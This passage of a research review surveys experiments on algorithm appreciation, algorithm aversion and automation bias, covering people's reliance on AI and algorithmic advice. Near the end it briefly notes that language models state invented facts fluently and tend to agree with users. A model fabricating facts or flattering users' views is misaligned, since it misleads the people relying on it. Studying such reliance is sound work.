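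Participants gave the person's advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They preferred the algorithm, as usual, but these weights fell short of the ideal by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm. The same people therefore showed both algorithm appreciation and under-reliance on the algorithm.

People seem to be similarly cautious with newer systems. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, most participants changed their portfolios in the direction the AI recommended. But they still gave considerable weight to their first choice, and they often made further changes that the AI had not suggested. The experiment included no human adviser, so it didn't measure whether people prefer AI advice to human advice.

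The experiments by You and colleagues show a preference for algorithms, but they don't show that following the algorithm led people into error. The students in the 1999 flight simulator plainly made a mistake when they followed a prompt that the gauges contradicted, whereas someone who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate may well improve her answer.

A preference for an algorithm's advice is still suspicious if it persists after the algorithm's errors are disclosed. Without a performance record, people can reasonably guess that an algorithm is more accurate than a person, but they have much less reason to favour it if both have the same record and give the same advice. The abstract refers to the performance of "the advice source", so participants with a human adviser presumably saw a record too. If the records were the same, people who still favoured the algorithm were either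 going beyond the evidence or relying on some other belief, such as that a machine's future performance will resemble its past more closely than a person's will. Even if they were going beyond the evidence, their mistake could have been trusting the person too little.

### Wrong advice in the judge-advisor design

Other experiments have found the same preference, including one in which some of the advice was badly wrong. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three preregistered experiments, reported in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, in which a total of 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average guess of 5000 other people".

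In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. The weight of advice was about 0.11 higher with the algorithm label on easy photographs and about 0.14 higher on hard ones. In the second, each participant received advice under both labels, and the preference for advice labeled as an algorithm's appeared only on hard photographs. Logg and colleagues had found no link between this preference and how difficult people said the task was. Bogert and colleagues ran a stronger test because they varied the difficulty themselves.

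The first experiment also offers weak evidence that the algorithm label saved people effort. The two groups spent about the same time on their first photograph, before receiving any advice. Over the whole experiment, the group with the algorithm label spent slightly less time on each problem and became more confident in its own initial guesses. The difference in time was barely statistically significant.

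In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Suppose a photograph shows 100 people and a participant guesses 90. If the advice is 200 and she gives it a weight of 0.3, her final estimate is 123, and her error grows from 10 to 23. Even a moderate weight can substantially increase her error when the advice is far off, because the more wrong the advice is, the further it moves her estimate.

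Participants noticed bad advice and gave it less weight than good advice, by 11 percentage points when it came from the crowd and by more than 14 when it came from the algorithm. They therefore marked the algorithm down slightly more for the same mistake, though they still gave more weight to the algorithm label in the experiment as a whole. Noticing a bad estimate is different from reading about past errors, because participants can't use an average error of 8 points to work out which estimate to reject. They can see that an estimate of 200 is wrong for a crowd that looks like 90.

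### Replications with performance feedback

Two recent conference presentations come closer to You and colleagues' question. Schultze, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, reports that most judge-advisor studies find either algorithm appreciation or no difference between algorithmic and human advice. The few that find algorithm aversion have methodological problems. He also points out that most of these studies never let people learn that the algorithm was good but imperfect, and aversion is supposed to arise only once they know that.

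In two preregistered studies reported in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues supplied the missing information by giving participants feedback showing that the algorithm performed well but made errors. Participants followed the algorithm more than the human from the start, although the team had expected aversion. The researchers had hoped to reduce this aversion by presenting the advice as a joint product of an algorithm and a human, but the joint advice did no better than the algorithm's alone. Schultze is also an author of this work, and his own talk describes a similar preregistered study, so the two presentations may overlap and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

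These results support the finding that people can learn of an algorithm's errors and still prefer it. They are also consistent with the result for the elaborated format, which reduced the preference but, as far as the abstract reports, did not reverse it.

### Where the preference disappears

The human adviser in these experiments is usually a stranger or a crowd of strangers, which may affect the preference. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared a human expert with two kinds of AI in a forecasting task. Participants gave the expert an estimated weight of 0.55, the same as a "personal AI". An "enterprise AI" received 0.65, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 0.79, so the data can't establish that participants gave it more weight. *Knowing About Knowing* cites earlier work suggesting that researchers' descriptions of each adviser affect how competent it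 seems, which could explain why studies of appreciation and aversion disagree.

A stated preference may not change behaviour, either. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for a source did not predict whether or how they used its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had people discuss a donation with a language model or with another person. They rated the model's advice more highly, but the final donations of those who received it were no different from those of people who talked to a human or received no advice. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had, but the result for donations held when the researchers looked only at those who believed it.

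Since the 2022 paper, Yang and Li have found a case where people preferred to have a human involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of a large European savings bank, who received investment advice either from an AI alone or from a human banker working with an AI. According to a press release from HEC Paris, the business school where Yang and Li work, the banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive without lowering its quality. Customers trusted the advice more on an emotional level, especially when they were uncertain, though they did not think the banker had improved it.

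Darrah and colleagues found no such benefit from adding a human to an algorithm. Their participants made estimates in an experiment, while the bank's customers decided what to do with their savings. People may well trust an algorithm to get a number right but still want a person's reassurance before they act on it.

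## When seeing errors makes people trust algorithms less

Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term. In its five experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't. This seems to conflict with You, Yang and Li's finding that people still preferred an algorithm's advice after learning its average error.

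### Betting on a model after watching it

In the first of the five experiments, 361 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates, using application details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same information.

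About 90 people saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, along with each student's true rank. A second group of the same size made their own 15 forecasts and saw the true ranks, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Before making ten more forecasts, everyone had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. Each forecast that counted earned them a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the student's true rank.

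People who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. The model outperformed people in all five experiments (2,367 participants in total), so those who turned it down usually did worse than they would have with it.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. If the detour was her own idea, she will probably not dwell on it, but if her GPS suggested it, she may hesitate to use the GPS again.

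Losing some trust in an algorithm after seeing it make errors can be reasonable. But choosing the worse forecaster is still a mistake, and people who had seen both sets of forecasts had the evidence to avoid it.

Participants made this choice before seeing any of the ten cases, so they had no chance to catch or miss a wrong forecast. The experiments therefore measure whether people will adopt a system, whereas automation bias concerns how people treat each output of a system they already have. A moderator might argue against buying the labelling system and still accept its wrong labels after her employer buys it.

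### Letting people adjust the forecasts

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up by the same three researchers, suggests that people dislike giving up all control. In its first experiment, 288 participants predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but didn't show anyone the individual forecasts before they decided whether to use the model.

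Only 32% of participants chose the model's forecasts over their own when they had to use them unchanged. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts. The groups that could change the forecasts also made more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model.

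An average error of 17.5 percentiles may have sounded bad enough to put people off the model. The bonus was $5 for an average error of up to 5 percentiles and fell by a dollar for every further 5, so an error of that size would have earned about $2. Someone who had never tried the task could easily imagine doing better.

People who chose the model did not use all the control they had. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those with ten overrides used all ten. In another experiment in the paper, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to people's willingness to use the model. In the paper's last experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to keep using it.

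This fits what people said in the 2015 experiments. They tended to think that algorithms were better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but humans were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. People who believe a model will sometimes miss an obvious exception will want to be able to step in.

Dietvorst and his co-authors propose reducing under-reliance by letting people adjust the model's forecasts, which makes sense when the model is more accurate than its users. But this does not make people good at correcting the model. If its average error is 17.5 percentiles, adjustments averaging 4.7 would leave an error of almost 13 even if they all went in the right direction. Staff who can override a system may therefore follow it more willingly but correct only a little of its error.

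### One bad forecast, then nine good ones

Someone who makes a single choice has no opportunity to regain trust in an algorithm. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) followed people over ten rounds of advice. Their 87 British participants managed flood protection for a city on a river. In each round, they predicted the next high or low water level, saw a forecast from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", and gave a final prediction. They lost tokens for every centimetre their sandbag wall was too high or too low.

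Both groups received the same forecasts. The first forecast was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. The other nine were good. Participants learned the true water level after every round.

Leffrang and colleagues expected the bad forecast to reduce the weight of advice more for the algorithm than for the expert. They found no sign of this in the second round, where the change in weight differed between the groups by only 0.007. But because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval was wide (about −0.26 to 0.28), and the experiment could easily have missed a substantial extra drop for the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found one with a larger sample.

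From the second round to the tenth, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it grew to 0.32 and became significant at the 5% level when the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations. This tentatively suggests that people regain trust in an algorithm once it starts performing well. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over 34 past periods, which may have helped participants see the first forecast as a fluke.

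### Finding out how good one is oneself

An adviser's error rate is hard to interpret if you don't know your own. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, told only some participants their own error rates. They asked 288 students at Osaka University to look at a year of a stock's prices and predict its price 30 days later. About half worked with an algorithm whose stated average error was 4.9%, and the rest with one whose stated error was 18.4%.

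Some students started the main task straight away. Others first made ten practice forecasts and then saw either their own results or their own and the algorithm's side by side. In the main task, each student made a forecast, saw the algorithm's, and submitted a final answer. For ten stocks they had to choose one of the two forecasts, and for another ten they could enter any number. The table shows the average weight they gave to the algorithm's forecasts:

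| What students knew | Good algorithm, choosing | Good algorithm, adjusting | Poor algorithm, choosing | Poor algorithm, adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's average error | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| That, plus their own practice results | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Both of these, plus the algorithm's practice results | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Students who had not practised and could adjust freely gave the two algorithms almost the same weight, although one had nearly four times the error of the other. After practice showed them that their own average error was about 8%, they relied much less on the poor algorithm.

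Their reliance on the good algorithm fell too, from 0.62 to 0.48 when they had to choose, even though they had just learned that it was more accurate than they were. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the students who saw only their own practice results had not seen the algorithm make any errors. They had apparently found that they were better at the task than they had feared. People can therefore come to rely less on an algorithm without any new evidence about it.

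The students who used the poor algorithm still followed it too much. Among those who had seen only their own practice results, the average error in the choosing task rose from 6.6% before the advice to 7.8% after it. They knew the algorithm's error rate and their own, and they would have done better to ignore its forecasts.

Giving a worse forecaster some weight can be sensible, though. If two forecasters make independent errors, the most accurate mix of their forecasts gives the algorithm a weight of roughly

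own error² / (own error² + algorithm's error²) = 8.1² / (8.1² + 18.4²) ≈ 0.16

That is very close to the 0.17 that students gave it when they could adjust freely. But errors in predicting stock prices are unlikely to be independent, because unexpected news pushes both forecasters' errors in the same direction. A correlation of about 0.44 between their errors would reduce the ideal weight to zero. The students may have applied a reasonable rule of thumb where it doesn't work.

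### Paying for advice that doesn't help

*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether people would pay for such advice. In the study, 311 students could bid up to 10 points for a forecast from an algorithm, the average forecast of professional analysts, or the average forecast of other students. Each student could buy from only one source and knew nothing about its accuracy. The computer drew a random price for each forecast, and students who had bid at least that much bought it at that price.

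Students' first bids averaged 5.0 points for the algorithm's advice, 4.2 for the analysts' and 3.0 for other students', though the gap between the algorithm and the analysts was only marginally significant. The algorithm was the least accurate of the three, and on average its forecasts were not worth paying anything for. Students who paid for its advice lost about 3.1 points per forecast, compared with 2.2 for the analysts' advice and 1.4 for other students'.

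In a second experiment, 201 students bid for advice from an algorithm or from experts in each of 20 rounds. After every round, they saw how accurate the advice had been and how many points they would have gained or lost by following it completely, whether or not they had bought it. Their bids for the algorithm fell by only about 0.05 points a round, and Hanaki and colleagues report that students continued to overpay.

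First-round bids for the algorithm were no longer higher than those for the experts, and students who bought advice followed the experts more closely, so this was not simply a preference for machines. Students raised their bids for the algorithm when its advice had improved their accuracy, apparently without considering whether the improvement was worth the price.

### Reading about errors and watching them happen

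These results may conflict because watching an algorithm fail puts people off more than reading its average error does. You, Yang and Li's comparison of formats offers some support, since a detailed list of errors reduced algorithm appreciation but an average did not.

But in the 2018 experiment, Dietvorst and his colleagues told people only the model's average error, and 68% still refused to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. Everyone saw the average, so we can't tell whether seeing it discouraged them from using the model.

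The Osaka experiment comes closer to a direct test. Seeing the good algorithm's ten practice forecasts, including the errors, did not significantly change how much students relied on it, even though its practice error of 5.9% was slightly worse than the stated 4.9%. The poor algorithm is less informative because its practice error was 10.1%, far better than the stated 18.4%, which could explain why students chose it more often after seeing its results. Students saw all the results together at the end of the practice stage, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to seeing the errors one at a time.

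Direct evidence that seeing errors is what makes people trust algorithms less is mixed. Participants in the flood experiment experienced a costly error and showed no extra loss of reliance on the algorithm, which is also some evidence against this explanation, though the sample was small.

### Comparing the algorithm with oneself

People may also judge an algorithm more harshly when the alternative is their own judgement, as Logg and colleagues found in their experiment on airline passengers. This explains why people trust algorithms less in some experiments than in others, but not why seeing errors reduces their trust. In one of the 2015 experiments, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, and those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it.

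According to Tse and colleagues, people in that same experiment who had seen no forecasts preferred the model to the other participant. The experiment therefore found both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. People can start out preferring an algorithm and lose some or all of that preference after watching it perform. The remaining question is why the loss is so much larger in some experiments than in others.

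### Making one choice or weighing each piece of advice

The explanation with the strongest experimental support is that people react differently to an algorithm when they must accept or reject it as a whole. In the 2018 experiment, 32% of people chose to use a model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, while about three quarters chose the same model, with the same stated error, when they could change the forecasts a little.

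Making people choose one forecaster for every case can also make a small loss of confidence look large. Suppose someone slightly favours the model, sees it make a mistake, and now slightly favours herself. If she can combine the model's forecasts with her own, her weight of advice might fall from 0.52 to 0.48, a change researchers would struggle to detect. If she must choose, she switches from always using the model to never using it. She might still trust the model more than a human adviser, and so show algorithm appreciation in a judge-advisor experiment.

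The difference between 32% and 76% doesn't prove that this happens after people see errors, since the people in that experiment had not seen the model make any. The experiment in which people with some control kept their confidence after the model erred is better evidence. The Osaka results also fit, because students without practice distinguished between the good and poor algorithms more when choosing than when adjusting. But they saw different stocks in the two tasks, and the researchers advise against comparing the tasks.

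### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Finally, people may lose trust mainly when an algorithm fails at something easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

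More errors led to lower bids, but which diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Errors on easy diagrams did make participants expect AI to be less useful to them. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at easy tasks. There is therefore direct evidence that such errors affect what people believe about an AI, but this experiment did not find a clear effect on whether they use it.

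An exploratory analysis found an exception: people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors if the errors were on easy diagrams. This result needs confirming in an experiment designed to test it, but people who know less about AI may be more surprised when it fails at something simple.

Absurd-looking errors also probably don't explain the aversion that Dietvorst and his colleagues found. Predicting how an MBA student will rank is difficult, so a forecast that is 20 percentiles off doesn't look ridiculous.

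The bids also suggest that people can react to errors, but too little. If the tool's past record was a fair guide to its future performance, a chance to use it was worth about 45 cents after one error in ten tries and 25 cents after five. The average bid fell only from 27 cents to 21, less than a third of the drop in the tool's apparent value. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to do so.

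## Why wrong outputs go unchecked or survive a check

The weak and strong forms of automation bias have different causes. The moderator who removed the post without reading to the end showed the weak form because she never checked the label. A colleague would show the strong form if she read the whole post, saw that the writer was condemning the slur, and still removed it because she assumed the system had detected something she had missed.

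More time might help the moderator read the post, but it may not help her colleague, who has already read it. Researchers often can't tell these two cases apart because most experiments record only what people decided.

### Checking takes effort

The simplest explanation is that people avoid the work of checking when they can. If so, they should accept more wrong outputs when rejecting one takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker looked at ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from the table. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they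 marked one as incorrect.

Workers with this extra step accepted more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra step may have discouraged workers from rejecting figures mainly when they were unsure, or having to find the right figure may have made them read the table more closely.

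If people accept wrong outputs to save effort, paying them for accuracy should also help. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. This result is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the bonus was small and most people could expect to miss it. The researchers also suggest the workers may already have been doing their best.

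Some errors were much harder to recognize than others. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Many workers probably checked these figures but couldn't see what was wrong.

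### Attention moves to other tasks

People can also fail to check because they are busy with something else. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias in terms of attention. When someone has several tasks and an automated system handles one of them fairly well, she sensibly gives more of her attention to the tasks she has to do by hand. How far she shifts her attention depends on the system's reliability, her workload and her attitude to technology.

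A person who relies on an automated system starts to look less often at the underlying information, such as the gauges in a cockpit, or looks at it without taking it in. Because the system is usually right, nothing goes wrong, so she has no reason to return to her old habits and checks even less over time. When the system fails, she either misses a problem it didn't report or follows a recommendation that conflicts with the gauges. If she notices the failure, she becomes more careful again.

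If competition for attention is the cause, the neglect should disappear when people have nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993. Their participants spent four half-hour sessions in a flight simulator, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. For some participants the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system missed far more failures than people with the alternating one. But when monitoring the engines was the only task, people detected failures well with either system.

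A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that heavier mental load worsens automation bias, but that the bias also occurs in people with only one task. Other tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey can account for single-task errors by saying that people looked without taking in what they saw. But this makes their account harder to test, because it then fits both people who never looked at the gauge and people who looked straight at it.

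### A run of correct outputs makes checking seem pointless

Suppose it takes 30 seconds to check an output. A person who checks every output finds an error about every five minutes if the system is wrong one time in ten, but only about every 50 minutes if it is wrong one time in a hundred. Each check is less valuable in the second case, so it is reasonable to do fewer of them. But she may also stop taking the checks seriously and miss the rare error even when she does look.

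In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants diagnose faults in a process-control simulation with an automated aid. After several trials of correct advice, the aid failed for the first time, giving one group wrong advice and another group none. Both failures reduced accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it much more. People who received no advice at least knew they had to work out the answer themselves.

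All the participants with an aid had the same run of correct advice, so this experiment doesn't show whether a shorter run would have made them more careful. Beck and colleagues did vary people's early experience, by making the first three figures all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how the workers handled the remaining seven figures.

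Other researchers have found that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Three figures may be too few to change what someone already believes about AI, or the workers may have judged each figure on its own. The aids in the older simulator experiments also worked correctly for much longer before they failed.

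### Responsibility seems to lie with the system

People may check less when they feel that the system, or whoever bought it, is responsible for the result. If so, holding them accountable for their decisions should make them check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as tracking the target, did not reduce these errors. Similarly, holding a moderator accountable only for how many posts she handles gives her no reason to check labels.

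But when Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional pilots in an earlier experiment, published in 1998, telling the pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Still, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Pilots are already accountable for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Careful pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

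Bengio and colleagues also report that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. But accountability doesn't always encourage checking. The Canadian judges and lawyers wanted risk scores because they might have to answer for their decisions.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Asking people whether they checked is therefore a poor way to find out, because someone who followed a false fire alarm may sincerely recall evidence of a fire.

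### Believing that the machine knows better

Someone who notices a contradiction may assume that the machine is right and she has misunderstood. If so, people who think more highly of AI should accept more of its mistakes. Beck and colleagues could check this for 1,230 of the workers in their study, who had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week before the task.

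Workers with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptical workers rejected more figures, including more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. In the study's abstract, the researchers call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. The experiment did not assign people their attitudes, though, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they did better.

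The sceptics also had an advantage they wouldn't have in most jobs, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Rejecting every figure without looking would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure would have scored 43%. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong figures and rejects 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% and rejects 10%. On these seven figures, the sceptic would make 1.8 mistakes on average and the enthusiast 1.9. But if only ten of 100 figures were wrong, the sceptic would average 21 mistakes and the enthusiast 13.

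The experiment supports the idea that a high opinion of AI leads people to accept its errors, but it doesn't justify hiring sceptics to review a system that is usually right.

In the 1999 flight simulator study, students followed most of the aid's wrong prompts even though they trusted the gauges more than the aid. A belief that the machine was superior therefore doesn't explain their errors either.

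### Cognitive surrender to chatbots

A chatbot can answer almost any question, so people can hand over a problem before they have thought about it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this "cognitive surrender". They add a "System 3", reasoning that takes place in an AI, to the division between fast intuition and slow deliberation (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Their paper, *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments with more than 1,300 participants.

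Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, and they did so more than half the time. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though some of its answers were wrong. In the later experiments, the researchers added time pressure, or paid people for each correct answer and told them how they had done. Neither change eliminated the harm from wrong answers.

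These experiments had a group without the chatbot, so they provide better evidence of harm than a count of accepted errors. But "surrender" implies that people barely examined the answers, and accuracy alone can't establish this. Someone who reads a chatbot's reasoning carefully but misses the flaw gets the same score as someone who copies the answer.

Shaw and Nave found greater surrender among people who trusted AI more and among those with a lower need for cognition. You, Yang and Li found the opposite relationship between need for cognition and algorithm appreciation. The two results don't conflict, because preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's is different from copying a wrong answer.

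### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Anchoring means starting from a number and moving too little away from it. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 estimated 25% on average, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%, even though the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

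Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, argue that an AI's answer works as an anchor. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. On one view, stopping there is a sensible trade of accuracy for time. If people treat AI advice this way, those with more time should move further from a wrong answer.

The researchers express the bias as a change to Bayes' rule. Someone deciding between "yes" and "no" combines three ratios, each of which measures how strongly something favours "yes":

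odds of "yes" = (own evidence)^α × (AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents are 1, this is the ordinary rule. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the AI's answer counts for more than it should.

For example, an AI that is right 85% of the time predicts that a student will pass a course. Its answer favours "pass" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. The person checking it had no view beforehand, and she finds evidence in the student's record that favours "fail" by 8 to 1. The odds of a pass are then 5.7/8, or about 0.7, so she should overrule the AI. But if her β is 1.5, she treats the AI's answer as if it favoured "pass" by 5.7^1.5, or about 13.5 to 1. The odds become 13.5/8, or about 1.7, and she follows the AI even though she has read and understood the record.

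### The flipped predictions

Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time by having online workers predict whether students would pass a class. The workers saw information about each student and a statistical model's prediction. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match that figure, though its real accuracy was much lower. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes the experiment in detail and criticizes it.

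The workers then judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers had reversed the model's prediction for eight of the students to make it wrong, which lowered the model's accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds were more likely to disagree with the reversed predictions than workers who had less time. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

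Collins points out that the result barely reached statistical significance and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. He also suspects an error in the results chart, because it shows workers almost never disagreeing with the predictions that hadn't been reversed.

His main objection is that following advice isn't anchoring. Any influence from the number on the wheel was a mistake, because the number was irrelevant. The workers, however, were given a relevant prediction and had been told by the researchers that the model was right 85% of the time, so those who believed this had good reason to follow it. They also couldn't adjust part of the way from "pass" to "fail", so the experiment recorded only whether they agreed with the model. They may have deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to, rather than starting from its answer and adjusting away from it.

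The model was actually 58% accurate, so its answer favoured "pass" by only about 1.4 to 1. A worker who believed the 85% figure the researchers gave her would have treated it as 5.7 to 1. A researcher who calculated her β from the true accuracy would get more than 5, even though the worker had only believed the stated figure.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues included a group that worked without the model. This group was more accurate than the groups with the model when the model was wrong, and less accurate when it was right. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, since the model was only about as good as the people. The researchers took the unaided group's better results on the model's errors as evidence that anchoring does harm. Collins replies that people with the model could have matched those results only by ignoring it completely.

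Collins argues that people usually rely on algorithms too little, because most algorithms in such tasks are better than their users. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues' 2018 experiment on adjustable forecasts. People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles were about as accurate as the model alone, and those who could overrule ten forecasts made them worse.

The objection seems right about the flipped predictions, but it doesn't show that people never anchor on AI answers. To test for anchoring directly, researchers could show people an answer and tell them truthfully that a computer had picked it at random. People who were merely deferring to a good adviser would ignore it, so anyone who still leaned towards it would be anchoring.

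### Looking for evidence that the answer is right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for existing beliefs. Someone who thinks the AI is probably right may therefore check its answer by looking for evidence that supports it. An answer that is wrong overall can still contain many true statements, so this kind of check can make people more confident in it.

Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read the language model GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and gave their probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for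 about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their probabilities a third time. The researchers had told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This was also true of participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found something that supported any of the model's claims. In one question, for instance, the model translated each Lojban word of a sentence about crying at a funeral. A participant could look up several of those words, find that the model had translated them correctly, and become more confident in its answer without testing the step that mattered.

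The research had some value, because people's confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right. But they reached the right answer about 74% of the time, and they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers unread. The half who also had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research did no better.

Ten other people answered the questions using online search but no AI answers. They scored 73% on average, about the same as the rest. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the model's answers, but with only ten people this may be chance. It would help to know whether the ten also became more confident in the wrong answers on questions the model got wrong. If they did, the online evidence may have been misleading for everyone, and confirmation bias would explain less of the result.

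An earlier experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether people accept wrong answers because they consider only one side. The researchers asked 192 people four questions each and let them discuss the questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. On average, the discussion raised the odds this group gave to the model's preferred answer about threefold, compared with about fivefold for the other half. This group was also more accurate when the model's preferred answer was wrong. But its overall accuracy was not significantly better, and the participants as a whole scored 71%, below the model's 75%.

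### Fluent and confident wording

People often judge a speaker's reliability by how fluently and confidently he talks. This works reasonably well with humans, who tend to hesitate when they aren't sure. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that it fails with language models, which can present invented facts in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. Models also add citations and a clear structure, as an expert would, and they tend to agree with what the user already thinks. A reader can read such an answer carefully and still accept it, because it has all the signs of reliability she normally looks for.

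The wording of an answer can affect whether people accept it, even when the substance stays the same. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, and most had help from a fictional AI search engine. People who saw some answers open with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", agreed with the engine less often and were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

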